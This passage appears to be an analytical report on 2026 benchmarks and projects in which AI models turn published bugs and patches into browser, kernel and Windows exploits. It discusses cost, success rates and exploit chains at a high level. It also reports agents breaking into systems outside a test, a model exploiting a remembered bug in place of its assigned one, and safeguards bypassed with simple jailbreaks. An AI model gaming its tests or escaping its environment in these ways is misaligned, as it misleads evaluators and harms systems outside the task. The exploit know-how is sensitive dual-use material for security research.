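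Because only the successes were retested, Mythos Preview never got a second attempt at the 741 bugs it had failed to exploit, and it might have exploited some of them even with defences on. Its total of 45 therefore probably underestimates how many bugs it could exploit in two hours. The kernel rates are especially uncertain, since one more success would have raised Mythos Preview's from 25% to 33%.

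The time limit lowered the totals too. In a six-hour test with defences off, Opus 4.6 reached about 15 exploits in the first half hour and then almost stopped, while Mythos Preview was still adding exploits well after two hours. Counting those longer runs, the models together exploited 239 bugs, so at least 27% of the collection is exploitable with defences off, and it is unknown how many of the remaining bugs are.

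GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per task, or roughly $31,000 for the whole benchmark. Dividing that by its 120 successes gives about $260 per exploit, including the cost of failed attempts. The older GPT-5.4 was cheaper per task but cost about $420 per exploit because it succeeded less often.

### Bugs from fuzzers and bugs from people

Wang and colleagues think agents did worse on V8 bugs from ClusterFuzz because the bugs people report tend to be more serious and more clearly useful to an attacker.

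The supplied inputs may also explain part of the difference. Human reports came with the reporter's own triggering file. ClusterFuzz's crashing inputs are private, so for those bugs Wang and colleagues used the small regression tests that V8's developers had published with each fix. A regression test only has to show that the bug is gone, so it may be less useful to an exploit writer than a reporter's file. The result doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the bugs themselves.

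### ExploitBench and the V8 sandbox

*ExploitBench*, by Lee and Brumley, uses 41 V8 bugs and keeps the usual defences on throughout, including ASLR, stack canaries and the heap sandbox. The model starts from the patch, like an attacker who studies a published fix. It has 300 turns, each with some reasoning and one action. Lee and Brumley limited turns rather than time because some companies' servers are much slower than others.

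The benchmark groups 16 capabilities into five tiers, from running the patched code to code execution. The middle tiers include engine primitives, which work only inside the V8 sandbox, and general primitives, which reveal addresses or give access to memory outside it. Each model had three runs per bug, and the table counts a bug for a tier if any run reached that tier.

| Model | Triggered the bug | Engine primitives | General primitives | Code execution | Average cost per run |
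|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 | $35 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | $6 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $1 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $1 |

All nine models reached the patched code on at least 38 of the 41 bugs, which is unsurprising because the patch shows where that code is. The models publicly available at the time mostly got no further than the V8 sandbox. GPT-5.5 got past it on two bugs and redirected execution on one of them.

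The table shows that the sandbox also stopped Mythos Preview, the best model of the time, more often than any other step did. The model built engine primitives for 35 bugs but escaped the sandbox on only 21 of them (60%). It then achieved code execution on 18 of those (86%). Lee and Brumley put its chance of getting from engine primitives to general ones at close to 100%, but they calculated that only from the bugs where it escaped the sandbox.

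For most models, success depended heavily on the kind of bug. They did best on type confusions in WebAssembly, where the code is fairly compact and a model can follow the whole route from the patch to an exploit primitive. Bugs in the JIT compiler often cause no crash, and the model has to understand several stages of optimisation and when each runs. Mythos Preview's success depended much less on the kind of bug. Its 18 successes included six WebAssembly type confusions, three bugs from the JIT group and nine from an older, mixed set.

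Testing Mythos Preview three times on every bug cost about $25,000 at $204 a run, or around $1,400 for each bug on which it achieved code execution. These prices are estimates because the model was not on general sale. Google's v8CTF programme pays $10,000 for the first working exploit of a known V8 bug, several times the computing cost per successful bug. However, participants have to attack the version of V8 that Google has deployed, not the old one in the benchmark.

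### Grading by random challenge

Lee and Brumley's grading program tests whether an exploit can read memory outside the V8 sandbox. It places a random 64-bit number there and gives the exploit the address, and the exploit must return the number. The program repeats this for three rounds, with a new number and a different heap layout each time. The chance of guessing all three numbers is 2⁻¹⁹².

The checks for the top tier follow the same principle. An exploit proves control of execution by making the processor jump to an address that the grading program picks at random. It proves code execution by giving the target program's main thread a random name, which takes a system call that JavaScript can't make. In the main set of runs, 429 submissions contained a fixed address that the model had leaked earlier or guessed, and all of them failed when the memory layout changed.

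Lee and Brumley argue that their method in *ExploitBench* is more exact than *ExploitGym*'s because it needs no AI judge and gives credit for partial progress. They also object that an agent could run *ExploitGym*'s helper program in a way that has little to do with a real browser attack, such as through a debugging feature. However, *ExploitGym*'s method works on almost any program, whereas *ExploitBench*'s checks are specific to V8.

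Passing a random challenge proves what an exploit can do, but not which bug it used. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an *ExploitBench* task in which GPT-6 Astra, a later model, couldn't exploit its assigned bug and instead achieved code execution through another V8 bug from its training data. *ExploitGym* uses judges to reject such cases. Of the 226 secrets Mythos Preview captured, 69 came through a bug other than the intended one.

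Astra had failed on the same 2023 bug that Mythos Preview exploited using a plan experts had dismissed as too complicated. According to Cheng and colleagues, Mythos Preview's exploit worked almost every time, while the public exploits depended on chance. A perfect overall score can therefore hide a bug on which the older model did better.

A hidden secret also gives agents a reason to attack the test itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) refers to an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which agents running *ExploitGym* broke into systems outside the test. OpenAI then built a test from the hardest *ExploitGym* tasks and added tempting targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards off, tried to reach those targets in 56% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

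### Coaching, scaffolds and repeat runs

Lee and Brumley also ran every model with automatic reminders. The scaffold sent a reminder when a model had gone 50 turns without submitting anything, when it had used three-quarters of its turns, and when it tried to stop early. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse with the reminders, but connection failures also ended about three times as many of its runs early with reminders as without, so the reminders may not have caused all of the drop.

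With coaching, Mythos Preview escaped the V8 sandbox on 27 bugs, compared with 21 without it, but achieved code execution on 16 rather than 18. Across both sets of runs, it achieved code execution on 21 different bugs, so only 13 (18 + 16 − 21) appear in both. On the other five bugs it had exploited without coaching, it did not achieve code execution in any coached run. Either the reminders hindered it or its results varied considerably by chance.

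Lee and Brumley's figures on repeat runs suggest that chance played a large part. On the typical bug that Mythos Preview took to code execution, two of its three uncoached runs succeeded, so the best-of-three total of 18 is probably higher than a single run per bug would have given. This makes *ExploitBench* totals hard to compare with those from *ExploitGym*, where each model had one attempt. It also suggests that some of the exploits that disappeared when Wang and colleagues turned on the defences would have disappeared even with the defences off.

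The scaffold mattered more for GPT-5.5. In their paper, Lee and Brumley tested it in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, where it achieved code execution on one bug and cost $10 per run instead of $51. They called the gain real but small. Their public leaderboard adds a combination that the paper leaves out, Codex with reminders. It lists GPT-5.5 with that combination as building at least engine primitives for 32 bugs, escaping the V8 sandbox on 10 and achieving code execution on 2. Without Codex or reminders, it managed 13, 2 and 0. A company's tools can therefore greatly change a model's apparent ability, though even the best combination left GPT-5.5 far behind Mythos Preview.

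The two accounts of who ran these tests conflict. Lee and Brumley write that Anthropic supplied computing credits and had no part in the measurements. Cheng and colleagues write that Anthropic ran all the Claude models and sent the results and transcripts to the researchers, who verified them. The conflict is less worrying because the grading was automatic, rather than done by a human or AI judge.

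### Targets outside both benchmarks

Both benchmarks leave out the renderer's process sandbox, so for V8 "defences on" means only the defences around the engine itself.

*ExploitGym* includes no Windows, iOS or Android targets, and *ExploitBench* covers only V8. Neither tests models against Apple's memory tagging, for example. Both also supply the bug, so a model that does well may still be poor at finding bugs.

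Because neither benchmark measures weaponization, Lee and Brumley warn against reading their scores as the rate at which real attacks would succeed.

### Scores after May

A third benchmark, *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tests an earlier step, in which an agent only has to produce an input that triggers a bug. It contains 344 bugs in V8, the Linux kernel and Firefox's JavaScript engine. An AI judge checks how the input behaves on the vulnerable, fixed and latest versions of the software. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 58% of the bugs, while GLM-5, whose weights anyone can download, succeeded on 13 (about 4%).

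Lee and colleagues found that 99.1% of the inputs the judge accepted were valid, and that it accepted 97.2% of all valid inputs. The project also uncovered two previously unknown bugs in V8, including a sandbox escape for which Google paid $20,000.

In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gave newer scores on all three benchmarks. Because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 have strong cybersecurity safeguards, OpenAI used the scores of their less restricted Mythos versions.

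| Model | *ExploitGym* | *ExploitBench* | *SEC-bench Pro* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 70% | Not given |
| Claude Fable 5 | 28.4% | Not given | Not given |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 30.4% | Not given | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | 100% | 85.4% |

These numbers aren't directly comparable with the May results. Wang and colleagues' count of 120 exploits gives GPT-5.5 a score of 13.4% on *ExploitGym*, but Neowin reports that OpenAI's June figures put the same model at 25.95%. A longer time limit may explain much of the difference, since OpenAI ran Sol and Astra without even a six-hour limit. A version of GPT-5.5 for security work scored 39.5% in June, well above the later GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's announcement gives only one *ExploitGym* score per model, so it doesn't show how many exploits still work with defences on.

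The *SEC-bench Pro* scores come from an earlier version of the benchmark with 183 browser-engine bugs and no kernel bugs. OpenAI also added a second AI check because it found that the public grader sometimes misjudged which flaw an input had triggered.

*ExploitBench* scores also depend on the formula. Epoch AI explains that the original leaderboard averages the share of capabilities a model demonstrates in each run. By that measure, Mythos Preview scored 68%. OpenAI instead combines five attempts at each bug and gives full marks if any attempt achieves code execution. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity* quotes an earlier OpenAI table with scores of 74.2% for Mythos Preview, 78% for its successor, Mythos 5, and 73.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score rose to 78.5% after OpenAI slightly changed the scoring and updated its test system.

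Astra's 100% means it achieved code execution in each of the 41 tasks within five attempts, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried. The benchmark can therefore no longer measure progress by the strongest models. The score may also overstate Astra's skill, because the bugs are public and OpenAI had seen the model fall back on one it remembered.

OpenAI therefore built a new set from 20 serious V8 bugs that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data cutoff. The goal was code execution in V8 and in official Chrome releases for Linux. Astra succeeded 39.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 300-turn limit lowered Sol's score, which rose to 11.5% with looser limits.

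The drop from 100% to 39% doesn't measure how much Astra had relied on memorisation, because the new bugs may be harder and some may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules. But Astra could not have learned these bugs in training, and its success rate was still more than three times Sol's best. It also found two previously unknown vulnerabilities during the test and used them in its exploits.

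## Turning published patches into exploits, June to November 2026

A patch reveals the bug it fixes. Suppose the cinema's developers add a line to their booking program that rejects names longer than sixteen bytes. Anyone who compares the two versions can see the added check and conclude that the old one mishandles long names. This takes seconds if the source code is public, but for a closed program an attacker has to compare the compiled files. Tools match up the functions in the two versions, set aside those that haven't changed, and turn the rest back into something like source code, without most of the original names or any comments. Someone still has to work out which change fixed the bug and how to reach the faulty code.

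An N-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker has disclosed or patched but that remains on machines without the fix. Attackers can exploit it during the patch gap, the time between a fix becoming visible and users installing it. Open-source projects often publish a fix in their code days or weeks before releasing a version that includes it, and users then take more time to update.

Defenders could once count on attackers being slow too. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) notes that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's patch. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 N-days took a month or more to exploit.

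### An outdated Chrome inside a chat app

The patch gap is longest for programs that contain a copy of another program. Desktop apps such as Discord, Slack and Notion include their own copy of Chromium, and their developers may update it months late. In April 2026, Mohan Pedhapati of the security company Hacktron tried to get Claude Opus to exploit one of these copies. VPNCentral's *Researcher says Claude Opus helped build a working Chrome exploit chain* identifies him as Hacktron's chief technology officer.

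Hacktron's *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit* (2026) describes an exploit against Discord, which was using Chrome 138, nine major versions behind the current one. Discord also ran its main window without a process sandbox, so a full attack needed two bugs instead of three. The first was a V8 bug with no public exploit. Claude Opus worked from the patch and took a day to turn the bug into a way to read and write memory inside the V8 heap sandbox. For the second, Pedhapati chose a publicly disclosed sandbox bypass. The finished exploit opened the calculator, a traditional way to demonstrate code execution.

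The project took a week, $2,283 in model fees and about 20 hours of Pedhapati's time. The model tried 27 approaches that failed. Pedhapati ended sessions that weren't making progress and eventually picked the first bug, because the model hadn't recognised it as an easy one. The exploit ran in a test build of Chrome 138 with the process sandbox off, and a real attacker would also have needed a flaw in Discord's website to deliver it. The exploit for the first bug also worked on Pedhapati's everyday copy of Chrome, which had an update waiting.

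### Eighteen Firefox patches

Two months later, Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models could do this kind of work without a person steering them. They chose 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine that Mozilla shipped in February and March. For each patch, the model received the source code change, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the engine from before and after the fix. The model had no internet access, and the researchers removed Mozilla's regression tests, which can show how to trigger the bugs.

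The first task was to trigger the bug. A submission counted only if it crashed the old version and left the new one running. With three attempts per bug, Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the 18, Opus 4.8 triggered 11 and Opus 4.5 triggered 2. Mythos Preview produced its first crash in about 12 minutes and had 13 within 40 minutes. It was also much more consistent. Given 50 attempts at each bug, it triggered seven of them every time, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so for only one.

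The models then had three attempts to turn each crash into an exploit that read a random secret from a file that JavaScript could not access. The exploit also had to fail on the patched version, which helped show that it used the intended bug. Mythos Preview exploited eight bugs, Opus 4.8 two, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 one each. The other two models exploited none. In Anthropic's April test on Firefox 147, Mythos Preview had reached code execution through only four distinct bugs, so the June result is better evidence that it can exploit a range of bugs.

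As in April, the target was the engine in a command-line shell, so there was no process sandbox to escape. Xiao and colleagues don't list which memory defences were on.

Mythos Preview took about 12 hours to produce all eight exploits, assuming an attacker works on every bug at once. The researchers added each bug's fastest successful crash time to its fastest successful exploit time and took the longest of the eight totals. Working through the bugs one at a time would take longer, but the median fix was public for 19 days before Mozilla released it to users. Mythos Preview's first exploit took just under an hour and started from a fix that became public 18 days before Firefox 148 came out.

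A real attacker might have started more slowly, because Anthropic's test gave the model patches already identified as security fixes. Mozilla publishes these fixes among many ordinary changes and describes them in deliberately unrevealing terms, so an attacker would first have to find them.

### Windows patches without the source code

Microsoft doesn't publish the source code of Windows, so the models had to work from compiled files. Xiao and colleagues chose 21 vulnerabilities in the Windows kernel that Microsoft had patched in January and February 2026, after every tested model's training data ended. Each could let an ordinary user gain full control of the machine. The models received the files from before and after each patch, an approximate reconstruction of the old source code, a list of the functions that had changed, and Microsoft's short public advisory. They could run programs as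 an ordinary user on a virtual machine with the vulnerable version of Windows Server 2025.

The researchers had configured this machine to crash as soon as a program triggered a memory bug, which made them easier to notice. Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the 21 bugs, Opus 4.8 triggered 15, and Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 triggered 13 each. Mythos Preview's crashes cost about $2,200 in total.

Only Mythos Preview went on to gain full control. It did this with eight of the bugs, at a total cost of $15,700, or about $2,000 per exploit. In several attempts, Opus 4.8 could read and write kernel memory at chosen addresses and had found a leak that defeated KASLR, but it could not combine them into a privilege escalation. The number of bugs each model could turn into a crash differed by only three, so nearly all of Mythos Preview's advantage was in the later steps.

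The grading system recompiled each exploit, ran it on a fresh virtual machine and queried Windows for the account the program was running under. An AI judge then looked for cheating and confirmed that the exploit used the assigned bug. The judge allowed setup steps that matched Microsoft's documented administrator settings, so some of the exploits may not work on a machine with default settings.

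Microsoft's advisories predict how likely attackers are to exploit each bug. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 bugs "Exploitation Less Likely" or "Exploitation Unlikely". Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14, compared with 5 of the 7 that Microsoft considered more dangerous. The ratings therefore seem to be a poor guide to how hard a bug is for a model to trigger, but causing a crash doesn't show that a bug can be exploited. Mythos Preview also gained full control through a bug rated "Exploitation Unlikely", which is stronger evidence against the ratings, though one case is too few to estimate how often they are wrong. Xiao and colleagues think Microsoft calibrated the ratings to human researchers and may have to change them.

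The Windows patch gap begins when Microsoft releases the update, because nobody outside the company can read the fix before then. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service, updates an organisation's computers in stages. An update typically takes seven days to reach 90% of them, and the service does not force a restart until day 11. Xiao and colleagues calculated that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight exploits before any of these computers received the update.

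### GLM-5.3 and six Firefox releases

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, so few attackers could have used it this way. But anyone can download and run an open-weight model. In October, Epoch AI reported on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in August. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how the model built web pages that stole a file from the computer of anyone who opened them in Firefox. The visitor didn't have to click on anything, and the same attack could have taken saved passwords or login cookies.

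The test included the step that Anthropic had left out. According to *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German news report on the study, GLM-5.3 received a version of Firefox, some simple tools and everything public up to that version's release day. It was told to look for fixes that had not yet reached the released browser. It then worked alone, picking out the security fixes, choosing which to exploit and planning the chain.

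The attack worked on all six versions of Firefox that were current between September 17 and October 26. Each version took between 12 and 48 hours and cost about $1,000, not counting the work of Epoch's researchers, who built a realistic offline environment and ran preliminary tests. They spent more than $100,000 in total on model fees for the Firefox experiments.

Unlike the earlier Firefox tests, this one used the whole browser with its normal protections. In one attempt, GLM-5.3 used an upcoming fix for a memory bug to read and change memory inside the browser, but it needed several more stages to open the target file. For the most recent versions, one of these stages used an unpublished vulnerability. According to the Russian news report *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), this vulnerability let the exploit escape the renderer process's sandbox. The attacker could then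 read the user's files but did not have full control of the machine.

The six successes are not fully independent. They cover three major versions of Firefox and one small update to each, and GLM-5.3 found the same unpublished bug in every attempt on the latest versions. Epoch reported the bug to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on October 27. Epoch's researchers expect similar attacks to be substantially harder against that version, though Cornelißen notes that it is still unclear whether they would work.

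The researchers spent about another $100,000 on similar attacks on Chrome, but these failed. Chrome's V8 heap sandbox may be part of the reason. Ament and colleagues warn against treating the failure as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

Mozilla's findings are consistent with Epoch's. Antipov (2026) reports in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* that Mozilla had seen signs that GLM-5.3 could exploit some of the bugs that stronger models had found and Mozilla had fixed. Since February, Firefox's developers had shipped more than seven times as many security fixes as in the same period of 2025, and each fix can help attackers until users install it. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) note in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Firefox moved to a faster release cycle in September,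 so GLM-5.3 probably had less time between fix and release than the 19 days in Anthropic's study.

### How far open-weight models trail

Government institutes measure the lag of open-weight models by finding an older closed model with similar scores and comparing release dates. Britain's AI Security Institute did this for GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, in its July 2026 paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short security tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

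The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also rated GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6. But its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows a wide gap between GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview in exploit writing. GLM-5.2 demonstrated 21% of the capabilities in *ExploitBench*, and Mythos Preview demonstrated 57%.

The gap was even clearer at the last step, code execution. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model that came out in July and beat GLM-5.2 overall. It achieved code execution on none of the 41 *ExploitBench* bugs, while the best closed models averaged 20. Mythos Preview had been achieving code execution since April. A model can therefore be a few months behind overall but further behind at turning bugs into full exploits.

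GLM-5.3 seems to have closed some of that gap, but estimates of how much differ. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that it matches the best closed models from six to seven months earlier, averaged over many security tests. That would make it roughly equal to Opus 4.6, which rarely exploited even Firefox's engine alone. GLM-5.3's attacks on the whole browser suggest that it is better than that at writing exploits, although it had up to 48 hours for each attempt.

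Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, instead compare the model with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced only four months before GLM-5.3 came out. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. Their comparison is about the kind of work both models can do, and it doesn't mean the two are equally good at it. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but behind the leading closed ones.

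The lag gives defenders time to use the strongest closed models before attackers have a similar model without restrictions. Z.ai's safeguards add little to that time. Fasano and colleagues got past them in 64% to 100% of attempts with simple techniques, and Epoch's researchers, who presented their attack as a security exercise, met no refusals. Anyone who runs the model on their own computers can also remove its safeguards, and Z.ai can't monitor that use or withdraw the model.

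### Starting from someone else's bug

Giving a model the bug makes a benchmark easier than a real zero-day attack, but it is realistic for the patch gap, where attackers get the bug from the developers. It also makes these tests a good way to measure exploit writing separately from bug finding. Opus 4.8 could trigger most of the bugs that Mythos Preview triggered, so it had understood the patches well enough to reach the faulty code. It exploited 2 of its 11 Firefox bugs, while Mythos Preview exploited 8 of 14.

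But these tests used only bugs that somebody had already found and judged to be security problems, and the Windows set contained only bugs that can give an attacker full control. Mythos Preview's success rates of 44% on Firefox and 38% on Windows would probably be lower on a random sample of fuzzer crashes.

A patch may also supply only part of what an attacker needs, because a full browser attack takes several bugs and Mozilla may have a fix pending for only one of them. GLM-5.3 supplied the missing part with a bug it found itself. It kept finding the same bug, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model could do this.

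The Windows exploits started from an ordinary user's access to the machine, so they needed no browser bug. An attacker would have to get that access separately, then choose targets and avoid detection. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their figures leave out the time and resources this takes. They expect N-days to remain most dangerous for equipment that is hard to update, such as medical devices and industrial control systems, where an attacker who needs weeks to prepare may still find the bug unpatched.

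## Full exploit chains against current browsers and operating systems, August to December 2026

GLM-5.3 attacked Firefox with help from fixes that Mozilla had already made public. From August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the security company XBOW reported attacks on current browsers and operating systems using exploit chains that started from zero-days instead. Each company had at least one browser attack that escaped the sandbox around a web page. The companies have published very different amounts about what people contributed, and outsiders can check some of the results much better than others.

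### XBOW's Chrome chain

XBOW built its chain between August 2 and August 7. When someone loaded the attacker's page in Chrome on Windows, the page ran code outside the browser's sandbox and opened the calculator. The agents that helped build the chain ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public. Dolan-Gavitt demonstrated the attack in a signed copy of Chrome Beta, Google's early-testing release. Google's signature means that this was an official build, not one compiled with protections missing.

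The attack used three bugs to cross two boundaries, V8's inner heap sandbox and the process sandbox around the renderer. The first bug, in V8's compiler, let the page read and write memory only within V8's heap. The second, in Chrome's decoder for animated WebP images, gave the attacker one write at a chosen place outside the V8 sandbox. The third was in Crashpad, Chrome's crash handler, which runs outside the process sandbox. It turned the single write into code execution there. The attacker would still need a kernel bug to take full control of the machine.

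The V8 sandbox had no flaw here. According to Dolan-Gavitt, the image decoder's bug depended on a property that the sandbox deliberately doesn't enforce, and Blink, the part of Chrome that lays out and draws pages, wrongly relied on that property. V8's developers had found much the same weakness in their own older code.

The May benchmarks *ExploitBench* and *ExploitGym* run V8 in a bare shell, so the model doesn't have to escape the process sandbox, but it also can't use the image decoders and other browser code that handle V8's data. A whole browser therefore adds a second sandbox to escape, but also offers more ways out of V8's own sandbox.

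### Six days and the months before them

XBOW split the work of building an exploit into parallel campaigns with narrower goals: searching broadly for bugs, corrupting memory in V8, escaping the V8 sandbox, escaping the renderer's sandbox, and joining the parts. The agents searched Chrome's source code, tested ideas, wrote proofs of concept and developed the exploit's stages. XBOW's researchers chose the targets, supplied context, challenged results, redirected searches and decided which parts to join.

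Heelan's 2019 tools also needed a person to divide an exploit into stages, but each stage, such as placing two blocks of memory side by side, was small enough for a search program to score. XBOW's agents could take on a stage as large as escaping the V8 sandbox, which is a research project in itself, while people still planned the stages and judged whether each one was making progress.

XBOW also prepared backup routes and gave each stage a clean interface, so that it could replace one part without rebuilding the rest. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026) reports that this let XBOW keep one version of the chain working by replacing a part that relied on a bug Google turned out to know about already. Only a team that finds more bugs than it needs can have spares, and such a surplus used to be rare in exploit development.

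XBOW used its logs to reconstruct the model charges, which came to roughly $40,000. Google's $250,000 award was about six times that amount, but it also had to cover people's time and earlier work.

XBOW set itself the challenge at a staff meeting in January, and its first full Chrome chain took two months. *Journey to Root, Episode I*, from another company, Calif, describes how a team used Gemini, Claude and Codex for most of the work on a five-bug chain. The team found the first bug in March 2026, began the chain in April and had a reliable exploit by the first week of June. Google paid the team $117,000.

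| Work | Who did it | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| XBOW's estimate for the time before language models | Four people | 6–9 months | Full Chrome chain |
| Calif's chain | People using several AI tools | 3 months, part-time | From V8 to Chrome's graphics process |
| XBOW's first chain | Researchers and agents | 2 months | Full Chrome chain |
| XBOW's awarded chain | One researcher directing agents | 6 days | Full Chrome chain |

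XBOW's estimate comes to 24 to 36 person-months. Six days of one researcher's time is about a fifth of a person-month, which would mean the awarded chain needed 120 to 180 times less human work. That ratio is far too high, because it leaves out everything XBOW had learned and built since January. It also assumes that only one researcher worked on the chain. The Hacker News names Dolan-Gavitt as the sole researcher, but XBOW's write-up refers to researchers in the plural.

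The first chain is a fairer comparison because XBOW had to learn the job while doing it. It took two months instead of six to nine, a speed-up of 3 to 4.5 times in calendar time, though the six-to-nine-month figure is one practitioner's estimate. The further drop from two months to six days could come from practice, better tools, a better model or luck with the bugs, and nobody has separated these effects.

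Calif's result makes the general picture more believable, because a different team with different tools also built a long Chrome chain within months. But Calif worked part-time and its chain stopped at the graphics process, so its three months can't be compared directly with XBOW's two.

### What Google's payment confirms

Google confirmed and fixed all three of XBOW's bugs and paid its top reward for a full chain. This is better evidence than most AI exploit claims have, because Google had to pay if it accepted the attack and so had good reason to look for faults. The payment supports the claim that the bugs worked together, not just that each one existed. It doesn't verify the six days, the $40,000 or the division of labour, which all come from XBOW.

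Google's release notes credit Dolan-Gavitt with two of the bugs, which it fixed on August 25 and September 3. The Hacker News could not confirm a public identifier for the WebP bug, and found that XBOW's announcement had listed it under the V8 bug's identifier.

XBOW received the first $250,000 award for a full chain under the rules that Google introduced in April 2026, but an earlier Chrome reward was just as large. SecurityWeek's *Chrome Sandbox Escape Earns Researcher $250,000* describes that reward, which was for a bug that a researcher known as Micky reported in April 2025. Micky's exploit escaped the sandbox and opened the calculator 70–80% of the time. The size of XBOW's award is therefore no sign that AI had done something human researchers could not, although the pace was new.

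### Anthropic's five attacks

On October 27, Anthropic published five attacks that an unreleased research model had developed. *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes the conditions and fixes for each, and *Claude Builds Five Exploit Chains Across Major Platforms* (Ticong, 2026) identifies the targeted Android phone as a Pixel 9.

| Target | Effect | What the attacker needs | Fix |
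|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome on macOS | Runs code on the computer, outside the sandbox | The user opens a web page | Chrome 156, October 20 |
| Safari | Reads the user's data on other sites | The user opens a web page | June 29, in version 26.5.2 of iOS and iPadOS |
| Android | Gets files, including photos, off a locked phone | The phone itself and a USB connection | Google has fixed it, according to Anthropic |
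| Windows | Crashes a server over the network | A server that answers HTTP/3 requests | April 2026 |
| Linux | Runs commands with full rights, without a login | A server that accepts multipath TCP connections | October 15 |

Of the five attacks, only the Chrome and Linux ones run the attacker's code on a remote machine. The other three are also serious, but headlines that treat them as takeovers of major platforms overstate them.

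The Chrome chain used four bugs. On a Mac with a standard Chrome installation, it opened the calculator within seconds of the page loading. One bug corrupted memory in V8, and another escaped V8's sandbox and took control of the renderer. A race condition in CacheStorage, a feature for storing web data, then leaked the memory addresses that ASLR hides in the more privileged browser process. The last bug, a use-after-free in Chrome's sign-in feature FedCM, ran code outside the renderer's sandbox.

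XBOW's chain had no separate bug for the information leak, so it needed only three bugs. Otherwise the two attacks followed the same steps, though in different parts of the browser and on different operating systems. Both started by exploiting V8, then escaped the renderer by attacking more privileged software in Chrome, without exploiting the kernel.

The chain used only four bugs. The figure of 62 that has become associated with it is the total from Anthropic's search of Chrome. It counts the vulnerabilities Anthropic reported to Google that received CVE numbers and had fixes by Chrome 156, all of critical or high severity. Thirteen were sandbox escapes, which helps to explain how the chain was possible, since whoever or whatever assembled it may have had several to choose from.

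The Linux attack goes furthest beyond what Mythos Preview had done in April, when all its successful Linux exploits needed an account on the machine. The October attack gives full control without an account or any action by a user. It works only against servers that accept multipath TCP, a variant of the internet's main connection protocol that can use several network routes at once. The danger to the internet as a whole depended on how many servers were using this feature, which could be a small fraction.

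The Safari attack defeats the separation between websites, so a malicious page can read the user's email or bank account if the user is signed in. It doesn't take over the device, but for many victims, having those accounts read would be worse than code execution on a computer with little on it. The Android attack is useful only to someone who has the phone in hand, such as a thief.

The Windows attack only crashes the server, which is all an ordinary proof of concept does. An attacker can repeat it to keep the server offline, but gains no access to its data.

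Microsoft patched the Windows bug in April, half a year before Anthropic's announcement, although Anthropic dates the research to "the past few months". An earlier Claude model may have found the bug, since Anthropic's April assessment included a hash for a remote denial-of-service attack. This is a guess, because the public record of the bug lists no finder.

### How much the model did alone

Anthropic's most important claim is that one model found several bugs and combined them into a working attack, which only a few specialist teams could do before. The company says this took "initial prompting" and "little human involvement". The Hacker News points out that Anthropic doesn't name the model or break down what people did at each step.

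"Little human involvement" could describe very different projects. In one, a researcher types a request and the model produces a finished attack without further help. In another, a researcher starts hundreds of searches, reads through the resulting bugs, picks four that fit together and asks the model to combine them. The second researcher may not type much more than the first, but choosing the bugs is one of the contributions that XBOW counted as its people's work, and it can prevent weeks of model work on a bug that turns out to be useless.

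Apple and Google credit Anthropic and Claude with specific fixes in their records, which confirms that those bugs were real. Google's notes credit "Xinyang Ge of Anthropic, assisted by Claude" for some of the 62 Chrome bugs, but not all. The order of the names is weak evidence of how the work was divided, because a credit line records who reported a bug and there may be a convention of naming a human. The credit is also no evidence that Claude worked alone.

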